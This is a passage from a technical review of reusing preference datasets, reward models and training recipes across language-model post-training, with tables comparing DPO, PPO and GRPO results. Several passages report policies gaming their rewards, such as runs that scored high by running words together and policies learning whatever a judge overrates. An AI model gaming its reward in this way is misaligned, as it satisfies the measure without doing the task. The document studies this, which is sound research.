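A little on-policy data still helped. In one series of experiments, Pan and colleagues added some of the policy's own answers as rejected answers. When these made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further improvement.

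Another experiment used Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset with about 4,600 prompts after filtering. Every version raised the AlpacaEval win rate but lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7. The same reused data can therefore improve one skill and harm another.

### Five public datasets on eight policies

If datasets transfer well, the best one for one policy should also be the best for others. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained policies on five public datasets using the same DPO settings throughout. They used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that had been fine-tuned on the same Tülu data, then added six other models. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks:

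| Starting policy | Before DPO | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 44.9 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM 3 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
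| Instella 3B | 43.5 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| SmolLM 2 1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.3 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 |

TuluDPO came first among the five datasets for all eight policies. Some of its answers come from a Tülu policy very similar to the Llama policy here, but the Llama policy gained less (3.9 points) than OLMo 2 1B and SmolLM 3 3B (4.3 points each). TuluDPO is also by far the largest of the datasets and overlaps with UltraFeedback, so its lead may come as much from its size and coverage as from the quality of individual pairs.

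The ranking below first place depends on the policy. ORPO beat UltraFeedback on three policies and lost to it on the other five, by nearly four points on SmolLM 3 3B. Five of the 40 combinations, all on the two SmolLM models, ended below the starting score, by at most 1.4 points.

Averages also hide side effects that differ between models. Code-Preference-Pairs raised both Llama's and Qwen's scores on the coding test HumanEval by about 12 points. But on ARC-C, a set of science questions, Llama's score fell from 55 to 45 while Qwen's stayed at about 59, so testing the dataset only on Qwen would not have revealed the loss.

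Djuhera and colleagues did not train any policy on its own answers, so their results show that public data usually helps, but not how much more the policies would have improved with on-policy data.

### Mixing datasets for reward models

A borrower can also use preference data to train a new reward model, and here too can combine datasets. Malik and colleagues found that the Skywork data helped reward models judge whether responses were safe and on topic, while the Tülu data helped them judge factual accuracy. Training on both gave the best average on RewardBench 2 for every base model they tried, although the choice of base model also affects a reward model's accuracy.

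A dataset that improves a reward model's benchmark score may still be the wrong one for training a policy. Among Malik and colleagues' matched reward models, those trained only on Skywork data scored higher on the benchmark than those trained only on Tülu data, but produced worse policies with PPO. This may be because the Tülu data includes some of the policy's own answers. Models trained on a mixture of the two did well on both measures.

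### Is borrowed data simply worse data?

Borrowed data might also work poorly because it contains errors, which would cause problems for its original model too. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) checked HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of human preferences, by having GPT-4 judge each of about 76,000 training pairs four times. They removed roughly 5% of the pairs as toxic, empty, repeated or too close to call. GPT-4 disagreed with the human label on another 20,938 pairs, more than a quarter of the total, and the cleaned dataset includes these with GPT-4's labels instead.

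Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-7B, two models from different families, both scored higher after DPO on the cleaned data than after DPO on the original. Their average scores from the reward model Starling-34B were around −9 to −10, and cleaning raised them by 0.3 to 0.8 points. However, cleaning also replaced the crowdworkers' judgements with GPT-4's, and Starling-34B was itself trained on AI preferences. The gain may partly reflect closer agreement between the labels and the evaluator rather than fewer mistakes.

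Djuhera and colleagues provide stronger evidence that quality matters. A separate reward model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. From these four datasets and a fifth, they selected pairs that had clear prompts and labels the reward model agreed with, then added more examples of mathematics, code and instruction following. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but all eight policies scored higher when trained on it, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. They adjusted the recipe after seeing results for Llama and Qwen, but it also worked on the six other models.

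Poor quality therefore explains part of the trouble with using another model's data, and perhaps most of it for weak policies. It cannot explain why LLaMA-2-7B-Chat learned more from its own answers than from those of Gemma, a stronger model, or why Zephyr, after a round of training on UltraFeedback, learned more from its own answers than from those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also stronger.

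### Data compared with checkpoints

Malik and colleagues' PPO runs allow a rough comparison between borrowing data and borrowing a reward model. Compared with using matched reward models trained on the Tülu data, switching to Skywork data lowered the policies' scores by about two points, and switching the base model to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered them by nearly four. The difference comes from only three runs with a single policy.

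Other evidence also suggests that preference data transfers better than a trained reward model. The TuluDPO dataset improved eight policies from six model families, whereas the Llama-based reward models barely improved a policy that shared their pretrained model. A dataset is also easier to fix, because whoever reuses it can remove bad pairs, add missing tasks or have the answers judged again.

This advantage applies to reward models that score answers throughout PPO. When a borrowed reward model only labels pairs for DPO, it can be more valuable than borrowed answers. Zhang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Huang and Goyal all used public reward or preference models to label the policies' own answers. For the stronger policies, this usually worked better than also borrowing the answers. In DPO, as in best-of-N sampling, the borrowed model only has to rank the answers.

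None of these studies directly compares reusing preference data with reusing a trained reward model. A direct comparison would take a public dataset and a reward model trained on it, and use each to train the same policies from several model families. Both would need to be used with the same training algorithm, because otherwise differences between DPO and PPO could be mistaken for differences in how well the dataset and the reward model transfer. For example, researchers could train a new reward model on the dataset, then run PPO with the new reward model and with the existing one.

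## Can another team rebuild a published pipeline from its released parts?

At least one outside team has rebuilt a published preference-training pipeline and got similar results, but it had to work out several settings that the original paper omitted. When a rebuild scores lower than the original, the cause could be a missing setting, chance variation between runs or a real dependence between parts, and it is hard to tell which from the score alone. Most of the evidence comes from policies of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with reward models of up to 70 billion.

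### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarisation pipeline

In 2020, OpenAI used human feedback to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, and released data, code and some trained weights. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline from scratch in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and trained each size with four random seeds. As in OpenAI's work, larger models gave more accurate reward models and better summaries. GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

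Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's trend but not its exact numbers, since the base models were different. OpenAI trained its policy on a million samples, but the fine-tuning dataset has only about 117,000 posts, so they guessed that OpenAI had reused each post eight or nine times. OpenAI's paper also leaves a square root out of the formula for the scoring layer's initial weights, and the correct version appears only in the code.

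The paper lists more than 20 such details but tests few of them separately, so it is better evidence of what a rebuilder has to decide than of how much each decision matters. In one test, padding the text on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by only about 0.0005. In another, dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation made the summaries shorter and made them win less often, though summaries of similar length were about equally good either way.

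### What the weights leave out

*Puro-2B* (2026) points out that even a fully reproducible pipeline can cost too much for a small group to rerun. If the group downloads the weights instead, it has to make them work with the rest of a new pipeline.

Tokenizers are an obvious obstacle, because the same token number can stand for different text in two models. Malik and colleagues therefore ran PPO only with reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer. Converting between tokenizers is simple when a reward model scores only complete answers, because the code can turn the policy's tokens back into text and retokenize it for the reward model.

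Some PPO implementations, including Huang and colleagues', start the value function from the reward model's weights. The reward model must then share the policy's tokenizer, because the value function makes a prediction at every token the policy writes. RLOO has no value function, which makes it easier to combine a policy and a reward model with different tokenizers. Razin and colleagues used it to train Pythia policies with reward models built on Llama and Gemma.

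Rewards given partway through an answer are harder to transfer. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes a reward model that scores individual sentences. Tokenizing sentences one at a time does not always give the same tokens as tokenizing the whole answer, so the method finds each sentence boundary by its character position and looks up the matching token. Even a length limit depends on the tokenizer. OpenAI's 48-token limit for summaries became 53 tokens with Pythia's tokenizer.

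A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A reward model takes these markers as input, so it may score the same answer differently in an unfamiliar template. Huang and colleagues used a template for Reddit posts, with labels for the forum, title and post. They left no space after the last label, because a trailing space can disrupt the tokens that follow, and they shortened long posts by dropping whole paragraphs. None of the reproductions described here measured how much a wrong template lowers a reward model's accuracy.

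Rebuilding a pipeline also depends on how it handles the end of an answer. Many developers use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Training code ignores padding, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues' reward models also learned to give a meaningful score only at the end marker. In one example, the output is 0.65 there but −1.83 at the word "alone", two tokens earlier. A team that reads the score from the wrong position will get a meaningless number that it could mistake for a reward.

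The same written recipe can also run differently in different software. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced changes in seven open-source training frameworks. One setting, which limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, has a different name in each of four frameworks. The TRL framework has also changed its default KL coefficient, β, to zero, so a recipe that doesn't state β will run there without a KL penalty, even if the original team used one.

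*Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that TRL alone offers five incompatible versions of GRPO. It also cites a case in which two versions of the same answer-generation software produced different reward curves from the same seed. Many pipelines generate answers with one program and update the policy with another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that if the two differ in numerical precision, on-policy training silently becomes off-policy, because the policy learns from answers generated by a slightly different policy.

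*Rollout Cards* attributes gains of 7.3 and 15.7 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to a single correction in how training averages the loss over tokens. This probably overstates the evidence. The gains are relative to two other released models, and the test has only 30 questions, so they amount to about two and five more correct answers.

### The scale of the reward

A reward model's ranking of answers says nothing about the scale of its scores, but the right value of β depends on that scale. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write two answers whose scores differ by Δ, and a developer multiplies every score by *c*. The best policy then gives the better answer with probability

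$$\pi^*(\text{better answer}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c\,\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal KL-regularized policy with β at 0.5 favors the higher-reward response over the other with a probability of about 88%. Doubling every reward raises this to about 98% without changing the ranking, and doubling β to 1 as well brings it back to 88%. A team that copies β from one pipeline and takes its reward model from another may therefore run with a much weaker or stronger KL penalty, relative to the reward, than it intended.

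Reward models trained with the same recipe can still produce scores on different scales. On the validation data, the scores from Huang and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter reward models had an average standard deviation of 1.36, compared with 1.91 for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. If the scores for a policy's own answers differ in the same proportion, switching from the smaller reward model to the larger one with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05 has about the same effect as keeping the smaller model and lowering β to 0.036.

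The average score is even less stable, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gaps between scores. For the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models, the average varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Huang and colleagues, like OpenAI, corrected for this by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but the shift doesn't correct differences in scale.

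Adding a constant to every reward model score shouldn't affect training, but it does if the pipeline also contains a fixed reward. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to any summary that did not reach the end marker within the length limit. This is a penalty only if finished summaries usually score above −1. In two published examples, the largest reward model gave scores of −3.4 and −4.0 to finished summaries from a policy trained only with supervised fine-tuning. On that scale, the policy would have scored better by not finishing. A reused reward model with a different average score could make the same rule much harsher or turn it into a bonus.

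### The same recipe with a different model

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) varied the main parts of a pipeline in turn, starting from Tülu 2 13B, which averaged 56.8 on the paper's tests. DPO on different preference datasets gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0. Switching from DPO to PPO with the same data added 0.7 points on average. With PPO, four reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters gave results between 61.6 and 62.8. Replacing some of the training prompts with mathematics and coding questions lowered the average by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

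By this measure, the preference data matters most and the prompts hardly matter, though that order may hold only for this policy. When Ivison and colleagues applied the recipe to a policy built on Llama 3 8B, the same change of prompts lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9. The reasoning score fell most, from 60.8 to 40.6.

The policy may have become worse at reasoning, or it may have started to format its answers differently. Answer format alone can have an effect this large. In Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a 3-billion-parameter chat model scored 62.9% on school mathematics problems when the grader accepted loosely formatted answers, but 10.7% when the grader required an exact format.

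A KL penalty coefficient (β) that works well with one reward model may work poorly with another. Ivison and colleagues found that their 70-billion-parameter reward model still worked well with a weaker KL penalty, while the 13-billion-parameter one was more sensitive to the change. Larger reward models also performed better on prompts unlike those in their training data.

DPO's settings also transfer poorly. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on data released by the Olmo project. When they varied only the learning rate and β for the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst policies differed by 295 Elo points, which means the best would beat the worst about 85% of the time. DPO's total gain over supervised fine-tuning was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse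 than it was before DPO.

Mahadik and colleagues then replaced the preference data with UltraFeedback and tried nine combinations of learning rate and β. The best combination for the original data was still the best for the smallest model, but it was the worst of the nine for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Model size also mattered, since the best settings at 1.7 billion parameters were the worst at 4 billion. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these changes in ranking may be due to chance. Still, a team that rebuilds a pipeline with all its published settings could get poor results just by changing the model or the data.

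### How much repeated runs differ

A second run of the same recipe won't give exactly the same result. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent and found a spread of 1.6 to 2.0 points. One run used a different learning rate, so the spread may slightly overstate the noise. Reinforcement learning added about 5 points, well above the spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that retraining with new seeds caused about twice as much variance as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

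Variation between training runs can hide which of two rewards is better. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards and measured how strongly its behaviour depended on its written reasoning. One reward gave results of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, while the other gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. A team that ran each reward once could have concluded that either was better.

A run can also fail altogether by chance. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, two of the 1-billion-parameter policies were trained with the same data and settings as the other seeds, but moved unusually far from their starting point and learned to run words together without spaces. They earned high training rewards, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

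Repeating a run with a new seed measures noise only if the seed changes the run. Li found that a software bug had stopped the seed from changing the order of the training data, so supposedly separate runs gave identical results. After the fix, two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Li reran the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not those with 7 billion, so there is no good noise estimate for one of the study's main results, that SimPO, a DPO variant, rose from last of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion.

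Li also tested 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than the original. Some of the published improvements may still be real. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO but missed the significance threshold, which Li had made strict to account for the many comparisons. The versions also shared most of their settings, and Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest that some may have needed different ones.

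Even the same weights can get very different scores from one evaluation run to the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested published reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 random seeds each. On small mathematics tests, scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. Running one model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points. For several models, the reported gains from reinforcement learning fell within the normal variation of the starting model's scores. A team that downloads a checkpoint and fails to match its published score may therefore have done nothing wrong.

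### Telling the causes apart

If matching a setting closes the gap between a rebuilt pipeline and the original, missing information is the likely cause. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) used this test on implementations of the same algorithm for learning to play Atari games. It ran five trials of each implementation, then matched their differences one by one. Matching how they limited or averaged gradients did not help, but matching the number of frames per episode did. Correcting the inconsistencies removed the gaps between the high-performing implementations in three environments.

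Noise could explain the gap if repeated runs of one recipe differ by as much. Ruling out noise doesn't show that the parts depend on each other, because a part that is simply worse should do worse with every partner. To show dependence, researchers need to test at least two versions of each of two parts and find that the effect of changing one depends on the version of the other. In Ivison and colleagues' prompt test, which has this design, the new prompts lowered the Llama 2 policy's score by 0.4 points and the Llama 3 policy's by 6.9. That difference is much larger than the noise in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, but it comes from one reported score for each combination, and better settings for Llama 3 might have removed it.

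| Study | Can it rule out missing settings? | Does it measure noise? | Can it show dependence between parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Partly; it tested few details separately | Yes, four seeds | No, it rebuilt all the parts together |
| Ivison and colleagues | Largely, within its own pipeline | No, one score per combination | Partly, for prompts and policy |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Yes, within its own pipeline | No, one training seed | Partly, for settings, data and model size |
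| Li | Yes, all methods share one codebase | Up to 3 billion parameters | Partly, for method and model size |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Only for evaluation settings | Yes, for evaluation | No |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Yes, within its own pipeline | Yes, three runs | No |
| Malik and colleagues | Largely, within their own pipeline | Roughly, from two repeated pairs | No, they used only one policy |

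Malik and colleagues found a gap between matched and mismatched reward models that is probably too large to be ordinary noise. A missing setting is also unlikely to be the cause, since they trained all the reward models themselves. But they used only one policy, so they could not show a real dependence.

When another team can reproduce a pipeline by matching every detail, that is good evidence that recipes can be shared. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Tülu 3 recipe also worked on OLMo 2, but this is weaker evidence because the Allen Institute for AI developed both, so its staff could fill in anything the documentation left out. Neither kind of success is much evidence that parts can be swapped between pipelines. Huang and colleagues started each reward model from their own fine-tuned policy, so their successful rebuild did not test a reward model from another pipeline.

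## Which borrowed components do work, and under what conditions?

Borrowed reward models often work, and they do not need to come from the same model family as the policy. A reward model trained on Vietnamese summaries improved a policy that writes English ones, and reward models built on Llama and Gemma have improved policies from unrelated families. However, a shared family does not guarantee a useful gain. Even a program that checks answers against a key, which has no base model to mismatch, has an effect that ranges from almost nothing to a gain of nearly 80 points, depending on the policy. Most policies in these experiments have 1 to 14 billion parameters.

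### Reward models in a language they were not trained on

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, wanted to align models in languages that lack preference data. They fine-tuned a separate copy of mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, to summarise documents in each of six languages. They trained a reward model from each copy, using roughly 8,000 to 14,000 human ratings of summaries in that language. Then they trained each fine-tuned copy with each reward model, using PPO with β at 0.1.

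Native or advanced speakers compared 250 English and 250 Spanish summaries from each trained policy with summaries from its starting policy. The table shows how often they preferred the trained policy's summaries and how accurately each reward model predicted existing human ratings in the policy's language. Always guessing the more common rating would be right 59.5% of the time in English and 63.1% in Spanish.

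| Language of the reward model | Accuracy in English (%) | Win rate, English policy (%) | Accuracy in Spanish (%) | Win rate, Spanish policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.8 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 64.2 |
| English | 67.4 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.7 | 58.7 | 72.3 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 61.3 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 64.6 | 63.3 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 66.7 | 66.2 | 68.6 | 64.7 |

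All ten cross-language pairings beat the starting policy, and eight beat the reward model in the policy's own language. The margin of error is about six points either way, so the order within a column means little, but even the lowest win rate is clearly above 50%. Accuracy was again a poor predictor of win rate. The Spanish reward model was the most accurate on Spanish summaries by almost four points but produced the second-lowest win rate there.

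Wu, Balashankar and colleagues suggest that a reward model may be harder to exploit if it was trained in a different language from the policy's. An English reward model might overrate certain English words, which an English policy can learn to use but a Spanish policy would almost never write. As weak support, they report that word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63% in other languages. If they are right, some mismatch between the reward model and the policy protects against reward hacking, because a reward model's errors matter only when the policy can produce the outputs it misjudges.

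In these pairings, as in the ones that failed in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the policy and the borrowed reward model shared a pretrained model but differed in later fine-tuning. That difference is evidently not enough to cause failure. But summarisation is a much narrower task than their nine tests, and the policies here did not move far. They trained for only the last 1,000 of 3,000 steps, and their KL divergence from the starting policy never exceeded 4.4.

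The study also compares reusing the trained reward model with reusing its data, which meant machine-translating the ratings dataset and training a new reward model on it. With best-of-64 sampling and Google's PaLM 2-L as the judge, the original reward model won 58.8% of comparisons on average across the 30 language pairs, and the reward models trained on translations won 57.5%. Direct reuse was at least as good, and one reward model could serve every language.

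The Russian policy hardly changed with any reward model, including the Russian one. Its KL divergence stayed between 0.01 and 0.15, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the starting policy's only 50 to 52.5% of the time. The same six reward models changed the Vietnamese policy much more, and its win rates were 58 to 63%. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues did not tune the settings for each pair, so a different learning rate or β might have helped. Someone who tested these reward models only on the Russian policy would have concluded that none of them worked.

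### Public reward models across families

Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, to train policies that included two from another model family, Pythia. In all eight of these cross-family pairings, training raised the policy's ArmoRM score, by 0.094 to 0.176.

Their results give no sign that a reward model works better on policies from its own model family, although this is a rough check and the differences are small and noisy. Two of the reward models belong to the GRM series, one built on Gemma 2 2B and the other on Llama 3.2 3B. If a shared family helped, the Llama-based model should have its largest lead over the Gemma-based one on Llama policies. Its lead on the four Llama policies was at most 0.024, compared with 0.027 on Pythia-2.8B, and it trailed by 0.028 on Pythia-1B. ArmoRM is itself built on Llama 3 8B, which if anything should have favoured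 the Llama-based reward model.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* and *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* report the largest gains from borrowed reward models, but neither study tried a matched one. The gain in *Mutual-Taught* was for Mistral 7B Instruct, and there the reward model only had to rank answers for DPO. Borrowing can also go badly wrong, as it did when Shang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a reward model built on an InternLM model.

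A borrower no longer needs a large reward model to get good benchmark accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the smallest model mentioned here from its public family, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 70.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly above the 70.5 of the same developer's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 85.8. Huang and colleagues used that version, frozen, as their baseline for R2M, and the policy's gain was modest for such an accurate reward model.

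### Judges with written criteria

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model to score answers, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria). The language model was trained on many kinds of text, so another model's answers should be more familiar to it than to a reward model trained on one preference dataset. A rubric might help further by replacing a vague question about quality with narrower ones.

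*Reuse Your Rewards* gives some evidence that language models can judge summaries about as well as another person would, without training on answers from the policies being judged. GPT-4, PaLM 2-L and human raters all used the same written criteria of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. PaLM 2-L agreed with the humans 65% of the time in English and 66% in Spanish, while GPT-4 agreed with them 69% of the time in English and 62% in Spanish. People rating similar summaries agree with one another 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish.

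But those judges were grading finished policies. A policy that trains against a judge will learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, and the judge's general ability may not prevent that. In *R-Align*, the policy trained with the larger judge got much worse. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* held up better, but the questions had definite answers. Showing that the performance of more capable judges depends less on the policy would require training several policies with each of several judges, which none of these studies did.

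### Scores for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Whether it can serve a new policy should depend on what its scores mean. One common way to label a step *s* is to have a language model μ finish the solution many times from that point and count how often it reaches the right answer. The label then estimates

$$V^{\mu}(x,s) = \Pr_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x,\,s)}\big[\text{the final answer is correct}\big]$$

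which depends on μ by definition. Suppose a step sets up a difficult integral correctly. A strong model might finish correctly 90% of the time from there and a weak one 10% of the time, so the same step would get a high label from one and a low label from the other. A reward model trained on the strong model's labels could steer a weak policy towards steps it cannot complete.

Labels that record only whether a step is valid avoid this problem, whether they come from people or from a judge. They should therefore transfer better between policies, although the reward model can still misjudge steps in an unfamiliar style. Completion-based labels may also transfer well enough when the same steps improve both policies' chances of success, even if their success rates differ. These expectations follow from how the labels are defined, and measuring the size of the effect would require experiments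 with several policies.

### DPO-trained models as scorers

Anyone with the weights of a DPO-trained policy and its reference model can also use them to score new answers. The score, which comes from the DPO loss, is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have their own scoring layer. They trained both kinds on the same preference data and from the same starting models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Three of their five tests used preference datasets from other sources. Of the other two, one used familiar prompts with answers from Llama 3 8B models, and one moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles.

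Explicit reward models and DPO scorers performed about equally well on data like the training data, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On datasets from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in 95%. Across all five distribution shifts, the DPO scorers' accuracy was lower than the explicit models' by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

One possible reason is that the score adds up small changes over every token. If DPO training made each token of a certain writing style 5% more likely, a 200-token answer in that style would gain about 0.3 points at Lin and colleagues' β of 0.03, regardless of its content. An explicit reward model processes the whole answer before scoring it, so its score need not depend as much on style.

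Lin and colleagues then used each scorer to train Gemma-2B further. After a first round of DPO, the policy answered new prompts, one of the scorers labelled the answers, and the policy trained on those labels. Over two such rounds, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the DPO scorer. These figures come without error bars. The DPO scorer was the closest possible match for the policy because it consisted of the policy's own weights, but this did not make up for its weaker generalisation.

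### A reward with no base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to compare a policy's final answer with a key. The program has no base model, preference data or writing habits, and it does not become less accurate as the policy changes. This makes it the hardest test of any explanation based on mismatch. If the same program helps one policy and not another, the reason must lie in the policy or in how the training works.

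Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO. They used a correct checker and four increasingly uninformative substitutes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, and improved with all of them:

| An answer earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
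|---|---|
| It matches the key | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a boxed expression, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the random one. For Llama and OLMo models, the random and wrong-answer rewards nearly always failed, and some policies got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models' training data, correct rewards were clearly best even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

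Random rewards can change a policy because of clipping, which stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion. Random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, so without clipping the changes cancel on average. With a 20% limit, a token that starts at a probability of 50% gets no further increases above 60% and no further decreases below 40%, which tends to keep it near 50%. A token that starts at 85% can't reach its upper limit of 102%, so only its lower limit applies. Clipping therefore raises that token's probability on average, which is how random rewards strengthen whatever the policy already tends to do.

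A reward that strengthens a policy's existing habits helps only if those habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 61% of the answers with code right, compared with 28% of the answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Simply starting its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2% and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%.

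### Were the gains real?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen was mostly recalling the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this for any problem on a newer benchmark. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that uninformative rewards activate stored answers in Qwen models.

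Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, so training may partly have taught the policy to handle the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the related argument that reinforcement learning should at least beat a well-prompted version of the starting model.

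Memorisation does not explain every result. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that random rewards also improved Llama models and QwQ, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They dispute that clipping itself provides a useful training signal, and propose that random rewards do less harm to an accurate policy because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

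### The same answers and rewards, with different results

The best evidence on the policy's part comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained checkpoints saved at different points in the development of OLMo 2 7B, which have the same architecture and size, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. In one experiment, they took a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining and another from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Each wrote a set of answers, and Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to them. Then they trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each:

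| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Within each set, both checkpoints trained on identical answers and rewards, so the different results must come from the policy. Chen and colleagues' proposal cannot be the whole explanation, because the random rewards went to the same wrong answers for both checkpoints. Results also depended heavily on luck. In a separate experiment where the later checkpoint wrote new answers as it trained, it gained 26.8 points on average, but only four of eight runs produced most of that gain. At some other checkpoints, random rewards lowered accuracy.

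The gain from correct rewards depended even more on the policy. Training with them raised a very early checkpoint by only 0.4 points and the one from the end of pretraining by 79.5. Starting accuracy did not predict the gain well. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Because the reward is either 0 or 1, neither can have had an average reward variance much above 0.034 at the start, so a difference in initial variance probably does not explain the gap. The gain also depends on the task. After training with correct rewards, one checkpoint reached 97.5% on simple questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

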